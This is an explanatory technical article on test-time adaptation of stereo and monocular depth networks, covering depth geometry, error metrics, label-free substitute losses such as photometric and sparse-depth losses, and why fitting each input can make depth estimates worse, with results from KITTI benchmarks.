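# Test-time adaptation of depth networks: benefits in new environments and the risks of overfitting to each input

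## How depth networks measure distance, and why new places break them

A depth network is a neural network that estimates a distance for every pixel from a camera image or a pair of images. Builders of self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones use depth networks because cameras cost far less than lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance directly. Engineers usually train the network once, on a large collection of images, and then install it. Its accuracy tends to fall in places unlike those in the training images.

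One response is test-time adaptation, in which software on the vehicle keeps updating the network's weights (the numerical parameters set during training) while the network is in use, without human-made labels. This can recover much of the lost accuracy, but it can also reduce accuracy further. Without labels, the software cannot measure the depth error, so it has to reduce a substitute measure instead. If the substitute falls on an input while the depth estimate gets worse, the network is overfitting to that input. How likely this is depends a good deal on how the network estimates distance.

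### Two cameras

A stereo rig has two cameras side by side. A point in the scene appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the left and right images, and the size of that shift, in pixels, is the disparity. Depth follows from it by simple geometry:

Z = fB / d

Here Z is the depth, f the focal length in pixels, B the baseline (the distance between the cameras) and d the disparity. A stereo network learns the hard part, which is matching each pixel in the left image to the pixel in the right image that shows the same point.

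The camera rig behind KITTI, a widely used driving dataset, has a focal length of about 720 pixels and a baseline of about 0.54 m. With those values, a disparity of 10 pixels puts an object at 38.9 m, and a disparity of 9 pixels puts it at 43.2 m. An error of one pixel therefore changes the estimated distance by more than 4 m, about the length of a car.

For a given disparity error, the depth error grows with the square of the distance. Differentiating the formula above gives a depth error of roughly Z²/(fB) times the disparity error, the general rule stated in *Intel RealSense Stereoscopic Depth Cameras* (2017). With KITTI's values, You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-LiDAR++*, calculated that a one-pixel disparity error shifts the depth estimate by 0.1 m for an object 5 m away and by 5.8 m for one 50 m away. Good matching is accurate to less than a pixel. The RealSense paper measured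 a disparity error of about 0.1 pixels for cameras that project no light pattern of their own, which on the KITTI rig would mean a depth error of about 0.4 m at 39 m.

### One camera

A single camera has no baseline, so it cannot measure size directly. A point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead lands fX/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. Enlarging the whole scene multiplies X and Z by the same factor, so the point lands on the same pixel. A street and a perfect scale model of it can therefore produce the same image. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blank wall, which looks the same in a photograph whether it is 1 m or 5 m away. Focal length adds further ambiguity, since a near object seen through a short lens can look just like a far one seen through a long lens. Shape is also uncertain. *Toward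 A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) cites the Ames room, which is trapezoidal but looks rectangular to the human eye.

Some monocular (single-camera) networks therefore don't predict distance in metres. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes metric depth, in real-world units, from relative depth, which leaves the overall scale and sometimes a constant shift unknown. If both are unknown and D is a valid relative depth map, so is αD + β for any positive α. Relative depth is enough for blurring the background of a photograph, but a vehicle that has to brake needs distances in metres.

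A metric depth network estimates absolute distance from regularities in its training images. On a road, two obvious candidates are the typical height of cars and the camera's height above the ground. If the network has learned that cars are about H metres tall, a car that is h pixels tall in the image is at distance Z = fH/h, where f is the focal length in pixels. If the ground is flat and the camera is Y metres above it, an object that meets the ground y pixels below the horizon is at distance Z = fY/y. For example, with a camera 1.5 m above the ground and a focal length of 720 pixels, an object that meets the ground 27 pixels below the horizon is 40 m away.

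Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, tested whether MonoDepth, an influential early network trained on KITTI, uses an object's size or its position in the image to estimate distance. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into others at up to three times their original distance. When both size and position changed to match the new distance, the network's estimates followed. When only the position changed, its estimates still followed the distance, but were slightly too high and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same.

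MonoDepth therefore depended on flat ground and a familiar camera, and both assumptions were implicit in its weights. In *On the Synergies between Machine Learning and Binocular Stereo for Depth Estimation*, Poggi, Tosi and colleagues (2020) explain that monocular networks trained on stereo pairs learn true scale from the known baseline, but that the scale holds only if the camera in use is the same as in training. *Self-Supervised Scale Recovery for Monocular Depth and Egomotion Estimation* (2020) uses camera height explicitly, comparing a network's output with a version rescaled by the ratio of the camera's known height to its estimated height.

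### A few true distances

Depth completion is another way to get distances in metres. It takes an image and sparse depth (true distances at a few pixels, from lidar or tracked image points) and fills in the rest of the map. *Learning Image-Adaptive Scale Fields for Metric Depth Recovery* (2026) writes the task as true depth = s(x) · D(x) + t(x), where D is a monocular network's output at pixel x. The scale s and the shift t are estimated from the known pixels, and both may vary across the image.

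A few measured points can correct many others because nearby points tend to have similar depth errors. Yurong You and colleagues noticed that stereo networks usually detect a car reliably but place all of it too near or too far, in one example by about 2 m. Their correction links each predicted 3D point to its nearest neighbours and finds the weights that reproduce its depth from theirs. It then moves the points hit by a cheap four-beam lidar to their measured depths and solves for the others using the same weights, so a single laser beam can correct the depth of a whole car.

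### Keeping score

Four error measures are common in this field, and lower is better for all of them. The last column shows each measure for the single pixel from the stereo example, which is 38.9 m away but was estimated at 43.2 m.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AbsRel | Absolute depth error divided by true depth, averaged over pixels | 0.11 |
| RMSE (root mean square error) | Square root of the average squared depth error | 4.3 m |
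| End-point error | Absolute disparity error, averaged over pixels | 1 pixel |
| D1-all | Share of all pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than three pixels | Counts as correct |

RMSE gives more weight to distant pixels, where errors in metres are largest, but D1-all tolerates large errors there. *Stereo Matching by Training a Convolutional Neural Network to Compare Image Patches* (2015) translates KITTI's three-pixel tolerance into 3 cm for an object 2 m away and 80 cm for one 10 m away. At 40 m, on the rig above, a network's estimate could be anywhere from about 31 m to 58 m and still pass, so a low D1-all is weak evidence of accuracy on obstacles far ahead. The 2015 edition of the KITTI benchmark counts a pixel as wrong only if its error also exceeds 5% of the true disparity (Tosi, Bartolomei and Poggi, *A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties*, 2024). This loosens the test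 only for objects nearer than about 6.5 m.

Monocular networks that learn from ordinary video without labels have no metric scale, so researchers commonly multiply each predicted map by the median true depth divided by the median predicted depth before computing the error. *Calibrating Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2020) argues that this amounts to calibrating the network against an extra sensor, since the true depths usually come from lidar. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* (2018) points out that rescaling also hides changes in scale between frames. If a network predicts half the true distance everywhere in one frame and double in the next, a tree 10 m away jumps from 5 m to 20 m, yet both frames get a perfect score after rescaling. That paper instead uses one factor for the whole test set. *Full Surround Monodepth from Multiple Cameras* (2021) shares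 one factor among all the cameras on a vehicle, because separate factors would hide disagreements between them.

Jiang and colleagues measured how much of a depth network's error disappears after rescaling. They ran 11 recent metric networks on 4,406 images of everyday scenes, testing some networks both with and without the camera's true focal length, for 18 evaluations in all. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Failure rates ranged from 7.7% to 44% across the evaluations. After ideal rescaling, they ranged from 0% to 2.7%, and AbsRel shrank by a factor of 2.2 to 4.3. In 78.8% of the failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong. An improvement that appears only after per-image rescaling may therefore leave most of a vehicle's actual error uncorrected.

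### From city streets to a forest track

Domain shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it is used on. Tosi and colleagues list three sources of it for stereo: the look of the images (colour, lighting, contrast, texture), the camera setup, and the range of depths in the scene. Liu and colleagues note that early monocular networks trained on the rooms of the NYU dataset failed on KITTI's roads, and vice versa.

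Van Dijk and de Croon studied one network on one set of driving images, so applying their findings to a forest track is inference, but simple arithmetic suggests the errors could be large. The first assumption to fail is that the ground is flat. If the track ahead of a level vehicle rises by 2%, the ground 40 m away is 0.8 m higher, and the foot of a tree there appears 12.6 pixels below the horizon instead of 27. A network that used only the flat-ground formula would place the tree at 86 m.

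Ruts and roots also tip the camera, and MonoDepth corrected for pitch only in part. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped images higher or lower to imitate a tilt of two to three degrees, the horizon in the depth map moved by 71% of the true shift. At a focal length of 720 pixels, one degree of pitch moves the image by about 12.6 pixels. If the missing 29% of that shift enters the formula uncorrected, a tree at 40 m comes out at roughly 35 m or 46 m, depending on which way the vehicle tips.

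MonoDepth also needed a strong edge where an object meets the ground to detect it. When Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog into street scenes, the depth map showed flat road in their place until the researchers painted a shadow underneath. Cars nearly always have a dark line below them, but a trunk rising out of ferns often doesn't. Colour should matter less, since turning the images grey raised AbsRel only from 0.124 to 0.130. Replacing each object's surface with the average colour of its class, which removed texture and shading, raised it to 0.244.

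A forest vehicle may also carry its camera at a different height, which sharply reduced accuracy in simulator tests. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested single-camera networks that draw 3D boxes around cars. One network trained at car height scored 54% on the paper's strictest accuracy measure at that height, but 7% with the camera 0.76 m higher and 9% with it 0.70 m lower. Giving it the true depths raised those two scores to 39% and 35%, a larger gain than correcting any other single quantity. Raising the camera by ΔH moves an object at depth z down the image by fΔH/z pixels, and objects lower in the training images were nearer. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if a network's depth output is linear in image position, a higher camera makes it underestimate depth and a lower one makes it overestimate. A small robot with a low camera would thus tend to overestimate its distance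 from obstacles, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

Stereo avoids most of this because its geometry works on any terrain as long as the cameras stay calibrated. But a stereo network still has to learn how to match points between the two images. Poggi and colleagues show that a network trained on synthetic images did poorly on real road surfaces and reflections until it was trained briefly on real images.

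Foundation models, which are large networks trained on very varied data and meant to work in unfamiliar places, are the other main answer to domain shift. They have narrowed the gap a great deal, but scene content still affected scale estimates when Jiang and colleagues tested 11 such networks on ordinary scenes. In pairs of images that differed only in whether a table was empty, adding objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the networks.

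### Changing the network while it runs

Test-time adaptation grew out of offline fine-tuning, in which engineers train a finished network a little further on images from its new surroundings. Collecting true depths for every new place was impractical, so researchers found ways to fine-tune on unlabelled stereo pairs. Poggi and colleagues recount that without the need for labels, the extra training no longer had to happen before deployment, and researchers moved it into the running system.

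Test-time adaptation is a loop:

1. The network predicts depth for the current input.
2. The software computes a loss that needs no labels, such as the photometric loss, the mismatch between an image and the same view rebuilt from another image using the predicted depth.
3. It changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size.
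4. The network predicts again with the new weights, and the loop either repeats on the same input or moves on to the next.

*No Pose Estimation?* (Sung, Choe and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual conditions for test-time adaptation, in which images arrive one at a time and the original training data are no longer available.

How the software handles the changed weights after an update matters as much as the loss. In per-input fitting, the software updates the weights one or more times on a single input, keeps the resulting depth map, and then restores the source weights, the parameters from the end of training. A bad update therefore spoils only one prediction. However, the system must repeat the whole fit for every input and learns nothing lasting about the forest it is driving through.

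Continuous adaptation keeps the changed weights from frame to frame. A step or two per frame can then be enough, since each frame starts with weights already adapted to earlier ones. Poggi and colleagues note that early results are inaccurate and improve gradually. But mistakes also accumulate in the weights, and an hour of driving at ten frames a second, with one step per frame, produces 36,000 unchecked updates.

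Scheduled resets are a compromise in which the system adapts continuously but returns some or all of its weights to their source values at set intervals. A full reset also has to reset the optimiser state, the running record of past updates that many training algorithms use to choose the next one. Otherwise, old errors will keep affecting how the restored weights change.

The baseline for all of these is the frozen model, the same network with its weights unchanged, and adaptation does not always beat it. Sung and colleagues show a case in which adapting a depth network together with its pose network, which estimates how the camera moved between frames, produced worse depth estimates than no adaptation.

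## What replaces labels at test time, and why following it can cause overfitting

Adaptation software has four main substitutes for the true depths it lacks: the photometric loss, the error at a few measured depths, the disagreement with a hand-designed stereo algorithm, and a learned score of how plausible the depth map looks. Adaptation can overfit because many inaccurate depth maps do well on all four, as accurate ones usually do.

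### Rebuilding one image from another

Software can rebuild the current image from a neighbouring one if it has the right depth for every pixel and the right camera motion. *Feature-metric Loss for Self-supervised Learning of Depth and Egomotion* (Shu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the geometry. A pixel at column u and row v has predicted depth D, and the camera has focal length f and image centre (cx, cy).

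1. The software turns the pixel into a 3D point: X = D(u − cx)/f, Y = D(v − cy)/f, Z = D.
2. It moves the point into the coordinates of the neighbouring camera position: (X′, Y′, Z′) = R(X, Y, Z) + t, where R is the camera's rotation and t its translation.
3. It works out where the neighbouring camera would see that point: u′ = fX′/Z′ + cx and v′ = fY′/Z′ + cy.
4. It copies the colour at (u′, v′) in the neighbouring image to (u, v) in the rebuilt image.

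The point (u′, v′) usually falls between pixels, so the software blends the nearest ones. A small change in depth then produces a small change in colour, which gives the software a gradient to follow. In a stereo pair, the baseline is known and the cameras have no relative rotation, so the procedure reduces to a shift along the row by the disparity. With a single moving camera, the neighbour is the previous or next frame, and a pose network must estimate R and t.

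The next step is to compare the real image I with the rebuilt image Î. *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* uses this error at each pixel:

e = 0.85 (1 − SSIM)/2 + 0.15 |I − Î|

SSIM (structural similarity) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 when they are identical. The second term, the L1 difference, is the absolute difference in colour on a scale from 0 to 1. If SSIM is 0.9 and the colour difference is 0.04, the error is 0.0425 + 0.006 = 0.0485, so most of the error comes from the SSIM term.

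A smoothness term penalises changes in depth where the image itself has no edge:

S = |∂x d*| exp(−|∂x I|) + |∂y d*| exp(−|∂y I|)

Here d* is the predicted inverse depth divided by its average over the image. Without that division, the network could lower the penalty by shrinking the inverse depth everywhere.

Some pixels have no counterpart in the neighbouring frame, because another object hides the point or the point has left the view. The software therefore compares each pixel with both the previous and the next frame and keeps the smaller error, since a point hidden in one is often visible in the other. In training on KITTI, this change alone cut AbsRel from 0.140 to 0.122. A mask also drops any pixel whose error is no lower after warping than before, as happens when the camera stands still. The full loss is μ · min(e) + 0.001 · S, averaged over the image, where μ is 1 for pixels the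 mask keeps and 0 for the rest.

McCraith, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Monocular Depth Estimation with Self-supervised Instance Adaptation*, kept minimising nearly the same loss at test time.

### Measured depths and classical stereo

A vehicle with lidar or tracked image points can directly compare its depth map with those points. *ETA* (Chung, Park et al., 2025) averages the absolute error |D − z| over the measured pixels, where D is the predicted depth and z is the measured depth.

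A relative depth network needs one more step, because its output has no units. The software first finds the scale s and shift t that minimise the sum of (sD + t − z)² over the measured pixels. This is ordinary least squares, so s is the covariance of D and z divided by the variance of D, and t is the mean of z minus s times the mean of D. Suppose the network outputs 1, 2 and 3 at three points whose true distances are 4, 6 and 11 m. The best scale is 3.5 and the best shift is 0, giving 3.5, 7 and 10.5 m. The remaining errors (0.5, 1 and 0.5 m) can then serve as the loss for updating the weights.

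Researchers also use this fit to score finished depth maps, as in *Single-View View Synthesis with Multiplane Images* (2020). When the fit is used as an adaptation loss, it needs many points, because a line fitted to only two passes through both exactly, and the loss is then zero however wrong the predicted shape of the scene is.

Classical stereo algorithms offer denser guidance. Semi-global matching, a widely used one, compares small patches along each row of the two images and adds a penalty wherever neighbouring disparities differ. It uses fixed rules and no training data, so a forest can't differ from what it was trained on, as it can for a network trained on streets. The software runs the algorithm, discards doubtful disparities (for example, where matching left to right and right to left gives different answers), and uses the rest as pseudo-labels in place of true labels. But the algorithm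 still compares colours, so plain walls and reflections can cause errors here too, and an error that is the same in both directions passes the check.

### A learned score for depth maps

ETA (energy-based test-time adaptation) adds a second network, trained before deployment to detect bad depth maps. It takes a predicted depth map and the sparse depth, and outputs a coarse grid of scores, called energies, between 0 and 1.

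Chung and colleagues produce bad examples by slightly altering each training image and its sparse depth in the direction that most increases the depth error, then running the depth network again. They compute the mean squared error Δ of each patch against the true depths in the training data and set the patch's target energy to 1 − exp(−Δ/τ), where τ is a constant. A perfect patch gets 0, a patch with Δ = τ gets about 0.63, and a very bad one gets nearly 1.

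At test time, the energy network stays frozen. The software minimises a weighted sum of the sparse-depth error, a smoothness penalty, and the average of −log(1 − E) over the patches, where E is a patch's energy. It updates only a small layer inserted into the depth network's image encoder and the statistics of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network.

Chung and colleagues trained four depth completion networks on KITTI and tested them on three other outdoor datasets. ETA lowered the mean absolute error in all 12 combinations. A simpler method updated the batch-normalisation layers using sparse depth and smoothness without the energy score. In simulated fog, it reduced the error of a network called NLSPN from 1.31 m without adaptation to 0.78 m, which was most of the gain ETA achieved by reducing it to 0.55 m. On nuScenes, another driving dataset, the simpler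 method raised NLSPN's error from 2.66 m to 2.93 m, while ETA lowered it to 2.36 m. The two methods also update different weights, so the energy score may not explain the whole difference. ETA's outdoor error was only about 5% lower on average than that of ProxyTTA, the best earlier method.

Scoring regions separately mattered more. In fog, another network's error was 1.41 m with a single score for the whole map and 0.70 m with regional scores.

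A low energy means that a depth map resembles the network's good predictions on its training data, which is not quite the same as being correct. An accurate map of a thicket, full of thin trunks and gaps, might not resemble anything in a driving dataset, and minimising its energy could then make it less accurate. In the largest domain shift that Chung and colleagues tried, from KITTI's roads to NYU's rooms, ETA only cut the error of a network called BP-Net from 1.99 m to 1.32 m. The same network trained on indoor scenes reached 0.16 m after adaptation.

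### When several depths rebuild the image equally well

A single row of pixels is enough to show how the photometric loss can fail. Suppose a stereo pair shows a plain grey wall ending at a bright post. On a brightness scale from 0 to 100, pixels 30 to 38 of the left row are

50 50 50 50 50 50 90 30 60

The true disparity is 10, so pixels 20 to 28 of the right row have the same values. The table gives the brightness error at two pixels of the left row for five possible disparities, and the distance each disparity corresponds to on the KITTI rig.

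| Disparity | 8 | 9 | 10 (true) | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 48.6 m | 43.2 m | 38.9 m | 35.3 m | 32.4 m |
| Error at pixel 33 (wall) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error at pixel 36 (post) | 30 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

All five disparities rebuild the wall pixel perfectly. If the rows above and below look the same, adding SSIM over 3 × 3 patches rules out a disparity of 8, because the patch at that disparity touches the post. The other four, which correspond to depths from 32 m to 43 m, stay tied. In a real image, camera noise would break the tie, and a network that lowered the loss further would be fitting the noise.

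Shu and colleagues derive the same problem from the chain rule. The gradient of the loss with respect to a pixel's depth is the product of three factors: how the loss changes with the rebuilt colour, how that colour changes with position in the neighbouring image, and how that position changes with depth. On a plain wall the middle factor is close to zero, so the wall contributes almost nothing to the update. Its depth can still change because all the pixels share the network's weights, which the textured pixels keep changing. The photometric loss does not prevent an update that improves the post while moving the wall from 39 m to 33 m.

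The smoothness penalty helps by spreading depth from the wall's edges into its middle. But it is lowest when disparity is constant, which is correct for a wall facing the camera but not for a road running away from it. Shu and colleagues add that the penalty's effect reaches only a limited distance and that it tends to blur object boundaries.

At the post, only the true disparity of 10 gives zero error, but a network that starts at 8 has to pass through 9, where the error is twice as high as at 8. Gradient descent takes small downhill steps, so it won't get from 8 to 10 using this pixel alone.

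### Moving objects, reflections and wrong camera motion

The photometric loss also assumes that nothing in the scene moves between frames. Suppose the camera moves forward T metres while a car Z metres ahead moves C metres in the same direction. Solving the warping equations for the depth that best rebuilds the car gives

Ẑ = ZT/(T − C)

If the camera moves forward 1 m and a car 20 m ahead moves 0.5 m in the same direction, the best-fitting depth for the car is 40 m. For an oncoming car at the same distance that moves 1 m, it is 10 m. A car travelling at the camera's own speed gets an infinite depth, and *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* shows the resulting holes in the depth maps of networks trained on video. The mask for unchanging pixels handles the last case, but it would generally keep the slower car, because warping the car as if it were 40 m away lowers the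 error. A stereo pair taken at a single instant avoids the problem.

Reflections can cause depth errors with both stereo and moving cameras. A tree's reflection in still water appears as far below the surface as the tree rises above it. In a puddle, the photometric loss is lowest when the disparity matches the reflection, so a network that fits the loss closely could predict a deep hole where there is only a shallow puddle.

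With a single camera, errors in the estimated motion carry over into depth. If the pose network overestimates the distance travelled by 10%, depths that are all 10% too large rebuild the image as well as the true depths and true motion would. Rescaling each depth map before scoring it would hide this error.

Mistakes in rotation are harder to spot. In the earlier flat-ground example, the foot of a tree 40 m away is 27 pixels below the horizon. When the vehicle moves forward 1 m, that point shifts down by 0.7 pixels. An error of 0.1 degrees in the estimated pitch shifts the whole image by 1.3 pixels, nearly twice as much. On a rutted track, the network could easily change its depths to compensate for a bad pitch estimate at a bump.

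### How often the loss and the depth error part ways

In *On the Sins of Image Synthesis Loss for Self-supervised Depth Estimation*, Li, Drenkow and colleagues (2021) tested how closely depth error follows the photometric loss. They fine-tuned five trained networks with this loss on each of four small datasets: real streets, real rooms, surgical images and a synthetic room. After each of 200 passes through the data, they recorded the loss and the end-point error. They used true camera positions and left out hidden pixels, so errors in camera motion and occlusion could not explain the results.

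They counted an image as divergent if the rank correlation between its loss and its depth error was below 0.39 and statistically significant. (A correlation of 1 means the two always fall together.) On average, 54% of the held-out images diverged, compared with 61% of the images used for fine-tuning. The fine-tuning images are the closer parallel to test-time adaptation, which fits the same images it makes predictions for.

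Networks that started with large errors usually improved, while accurate ones often got worse. On KITTI, the end-point error of MADNet, a small stereo network, fell from 8.3 to 1.9 pixels, but the error of the more accurate GwcNet rose from 1.27 to 1.37. The worst case was STTR, another stereo network, whose error on the synthetic room rose from 2 to 22 pixels.

Li and colleagues also computed the loss using the true disparities. It was 0.12 on KITTI and above zero on every dataset, so the gradient would usually push even a network with perfect output away from the truth. The experiment fits the network more heavily than most test-time adaptation does, with 200 passes over as few as eight image pairs. Still, it suggests that adaptation helps most when a network is badly wrong and can easily harm a good one.

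### Many weight settings fit the same measurements

Sparse depth avoids most of these problems at the measured pixels, but does not determine the depth at the other pixels. Suppose lidar measures 10 m at both ends of a row of five pixels. The sparse-depth loss is zero for a depth map of 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, and also for 10, 10, 4, 10, 10, which has a tree trunk in the middle.

The network's weights leave the same freedom. For a small weight change δ, the depths at the measured pixels change by roughly Jδ, where the matrix J has one row per measured pixel and one column per weight. To a first approximation, any δ for which Jδ = 0 may change depths elsewhere without affecting the fit. The image encoder in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation* has 11 million weights, so with 500 measured depths, at least 10,999,500 independent directions of change would have no effect on the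 fit, to the same approximation. The starting weights, the choice of weights to update and the optimiser determine which fit the software reaches.

McCraith and colleagues show that accuracy can depend heavily on which weights are updated. They adapted a network to each KITTI test image separately, varying which parts they updated but keeping the photometric loss, step size and number of steps the same. The encoders extract features from the images, and the decoders turn those features into depth and motion. The frozen model had an AbsRel error of 0.115. Updating the encoders of the depth and pose networks lowered it to 0.097, but updating the depth encoder with both decoders raised it to 0.212. McCraith and colleagues think that fixed decoders preserve what the network has learned about familiar kinds of object. The runs may not have reached the same loss, so they are more direct evidence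 that the choice of weights matters than that equally good fits can give different depths.

McCraith and colleagues also tried adjusting the depth map and camera motion directly, without changing the network's weights. AbsRel barely changed, reaching 0.114 at best. The photometric loss seems to work only if the network spreads corrections sensibly from textured pixels to the rest of the image. But each update changes the network's weights, so too much fitting can damage its ability to do this.

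### When the substitute's gradient helps

Sun, Wang and colleagues, in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019), proved a condition under which one update on a substitute loss must lower the true loss. Let M be the true loss, which needs a label, with gradient m, and let s be the gradient of the substitute loss. Assume that neither gradient is longer than G, and that M is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. One step of size η then gives

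M(θ − ηs) ≤ M(θ) − η(m · s) + βη²|s|²/2

If m · s is greater than some positive ε, a step size of ε/(βG²) lowers the true loss by at least ε²/(2βG²). So a small enough step helps if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The theorem also assumes that M is convex, or bowl-shaped. A deep network's loss is not convex, but this inequality holds without that assumption.

Their experiments fit the theorem. The true task was naming the object in an image, and the substitute task was estimating how far the image had been rotated. Across 75 sets of corrupted images, the agreement between the two tasks' gradients had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from adaptation when they reset the weights after each image, and 0.89 when they kept them. Adaptation did not improve results for aeroplanes in video frames. Many of those frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and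 it is hard to tell which way is up when a plane is in an empty sky.

For depth, the result depends on whether the gradients agree. At the post, they agree if the network starts at a disparity of 9 or 11 but point in opposite directions if it starts at 8. On the plain wall, the substitute gradient is zero. The software can't check whether the gradients agree, because computing m requires the true depth. The guarantee also covers only one step, and gradients that agree at the start may not keep agreeing. Li and colleagues often saw depth error fall along with the photometric loss at first and then rise as the loss kept falling.

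### How far to trust a single input

Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) object in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* that gradient agreement only replaces one unknown with another. They instead explain adaptation as a trade-off between bias and variance. A frozen model is biased towards its training data. A model fitted from scratch to one new input doesn't have that bias, but its variance is high because it depends on the random details of a single image. In a depth network, bias could be a wrong assumption about camera height, and variance could be an estimate of the wall's disparity that depends on noise.

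They prove a result for a simple linear model. Training data have a covariance matrix Σ, and the label depends only on the direction in which those data vary most. At test time an unknown transformation turns each input into x̃, and the model finds its main direction again from the mixture

(1 − α)Σ + αx̃x̃ᵀ

With α = 0 the model is frozen, and with α = 1 it relies entirely on the new input. The theorem states that some α above zero gives a lower average error than the frozen model.

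The theorem relies on narrow assumptions. All directions except the main one must have equal variance, and the domain shift must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection of the whole data space. Moving from streets to a forest is a different kind of shift because it changes which shapes appear and how far away they are. The theorem also doesn't give the right α. In a depth network, the size and number of steps away from the source weights play a similar role, and nobody can tune them without labels from the new place. In their experiments, Gandelsman and colleagues trained their network to fill in hidden patches of each image as the substitute task. AdamW, a common optimiser, made the network worse unless they stopped early, while with plain gradient descent with momentum the network was still improving after 20 steps.

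### Recent frames or all frames

Fitting several video frames together can reduce variance. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams*, tested how many frames to use. Their networks segmented each frame into objects and surfaces, and adapted by filling in hidden patches. The continuous version kept its weights from frame to frame and took one training step per frame, on a batch drawn from the latest 16 frames (1.6 seconds). The offline version trained one model on all the frames of a video before predicting any of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

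| Method | COCO Videos, individual objects | COCO Videos, whole scene | KITTI-STEP test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 16.7 | 13.9 | 52.5 |
| Per-input fitting | 35.4 | 20.1 | 52.5 |
| Offline, all frames | 33.6 | 19.6 | 51.2 |
| Continuous, latest 16 frames | 37.6 | 21.7 | 54.3 |

The offline version did worse even though it trained on more data, including future frames, and even though Wang and colleagues used the true labels to choose when to stop training. They call the advantage of training on current and recent frames instead of the whole video "locality". A frame from ten steps ago probably shows the same room as the current frame, while one from 200 steps ago may show the corridor outside.

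Locality depends on the order of the frames. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the frames of each KITTI-STEP video, continuous adaptation did worse than the frozen model. Most of continuous adaptation's advantage over per-input fitting on that dataset came from keeping the weights from one frame to the next. It still scored 54.4 on the test set without a window of past frames. The window mattered more on COCO Videos, where it raised the score for individual objects from 36.1 to 37.6.

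Adapting the model is also slower, taking 4.1 seconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 1.8 seconds for the frozen model. *Forget, Anticipate and Adapt* (2026) reports a similar speed for sliding-window methods, which take up to eight hours to process a two-hour video of 7,200 frames, or four seconds per frame.

None of these tests measured depth, and they were short. COCO Videos has three videos of about five minutes each, and the longest video in KITTI-STEP lasts 106 seconds, so the tests can't show what happens over an hour's drive.

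The theorem in *Test-Time Training on Video Streams* explains the benefit of a short window. It bounds the expected excess of the true loss over the best achievable nearby:

excess ≤ (k²β²η² + σ²/k)/(2a)

Here k is the number of frames in the window, η is now the largest change between successive frames, β measures how strongly the loss responds to that change, σ² is the variance of the error in the substitute gradient, and a measures how sharply the true loss curves around its minimum. A longer window averages out more noise but includes less relevant frames. The best k is proportional to (σ/βη)^(2/3), so if frames change eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long.

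Depth networks satisfy the theorem's three assumptions to different degrees. The first, that successive frames are similar, usually holds, although a hard bump or a sudden move from sun into shade can break it. The second, that the true loss curves upwards in every direction around its minimum, is doubtful. A network with 11 million weights outputs only about 123,000 depths at 640 × 192 pixels, so many changes to the weights will hardly affect the depth map.

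The third assumption, that errors in the substitute gradient average to zero, is the least realistic for the photometric loss. Reflections and slow-moving cars push the predicted depth in the same direction frame after frame. If the errors have an average of size b, the term k²β²η² in the bound becomes (kβη + b)². A longer window still averages out the noise, but no choice of k removes b.

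## Benchmark tests that fit the network to each frame and then restore it

Per-input fitting is the easiest form of test-time adaptation to study, because mistakes on earlier frames can't affect a new fit. McCraith and colleagues ran the most detailed early experiment. Other groups have varied how much video each fit covers, what it changes, and how far the result may move from the first prediction.

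### Fifty steps on one pair of frames

McCraith and colleagues used Monodepth2, a single-camera depth network, with weights trained on 39,810 KITTI frames. They tested it on 697 other KITTI frames, so the experiment involves little domain shift. For each test frame, they took 50 steps of gradient descent on the photometric loss between that frame and the next one, updating only the depth and pose encoders. They kept the resulting depth map and restored the original weights before moving to the next frame.

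They chose plain gradient descent because Adam, the optimiser used in training, needs some warm-up steps. Plain gradient descent also keeps no record of past updates, so the software only has to restore the weights. They did not update the batch-normalisation layers because doing so made the network diverge.

The table shows the effect of the number of steps. The last column is the distance a vehicle covers at 15 m/s (54 km/h) while it waits for the depth map.

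| Steps | AbsRel | Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of true depth | Time per frame | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 0.115 | 87.7% | 0.022 s | 0.3 m |
| 5 | 0.102 | 89.7% | 0.291 s | 4.4 m |
| 10 | 0.097 | 90.5% | 0.544 s | 8.2 m |
| 50 | 0.089 | 91.3% | 2.354 s | 35 m |
| 100 | 0.086 | 91.6% | 4.626 s | 69 m |
| 200 | 0.090 | 90.8% | 9.355 s | 140 m |

Ten steps give more than half of the best improvement. After 100 steps the error starts to rise, which is consistent with the network overfitting to each input. The rise is small, and the error after 200 steps is still clearly lower than the frozen model's. But these are averages over 697 frames, and some frames may have reached their lowest error much earlier.

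Step size mattered far more. With ten steps per frame, AbsRel was 0.107 at a step size of 0.01 and 0.097 at 0.1, the best setting. Increasing the step size tenfold, to 1, raised AbsRel to 0.279, more than twice the frozen model's error, and a step size of 10 raised it to 0.451.

The frozen model's scores in these trials are almost identical to its scores on the test set, so McCraith and colleagues seem to have chosen these settings on the test frames. That makes their main result somewhat optimistic. Choosing settings this way also requires true depths, which a vehicle entering an unfamiliar forest doesn't have.

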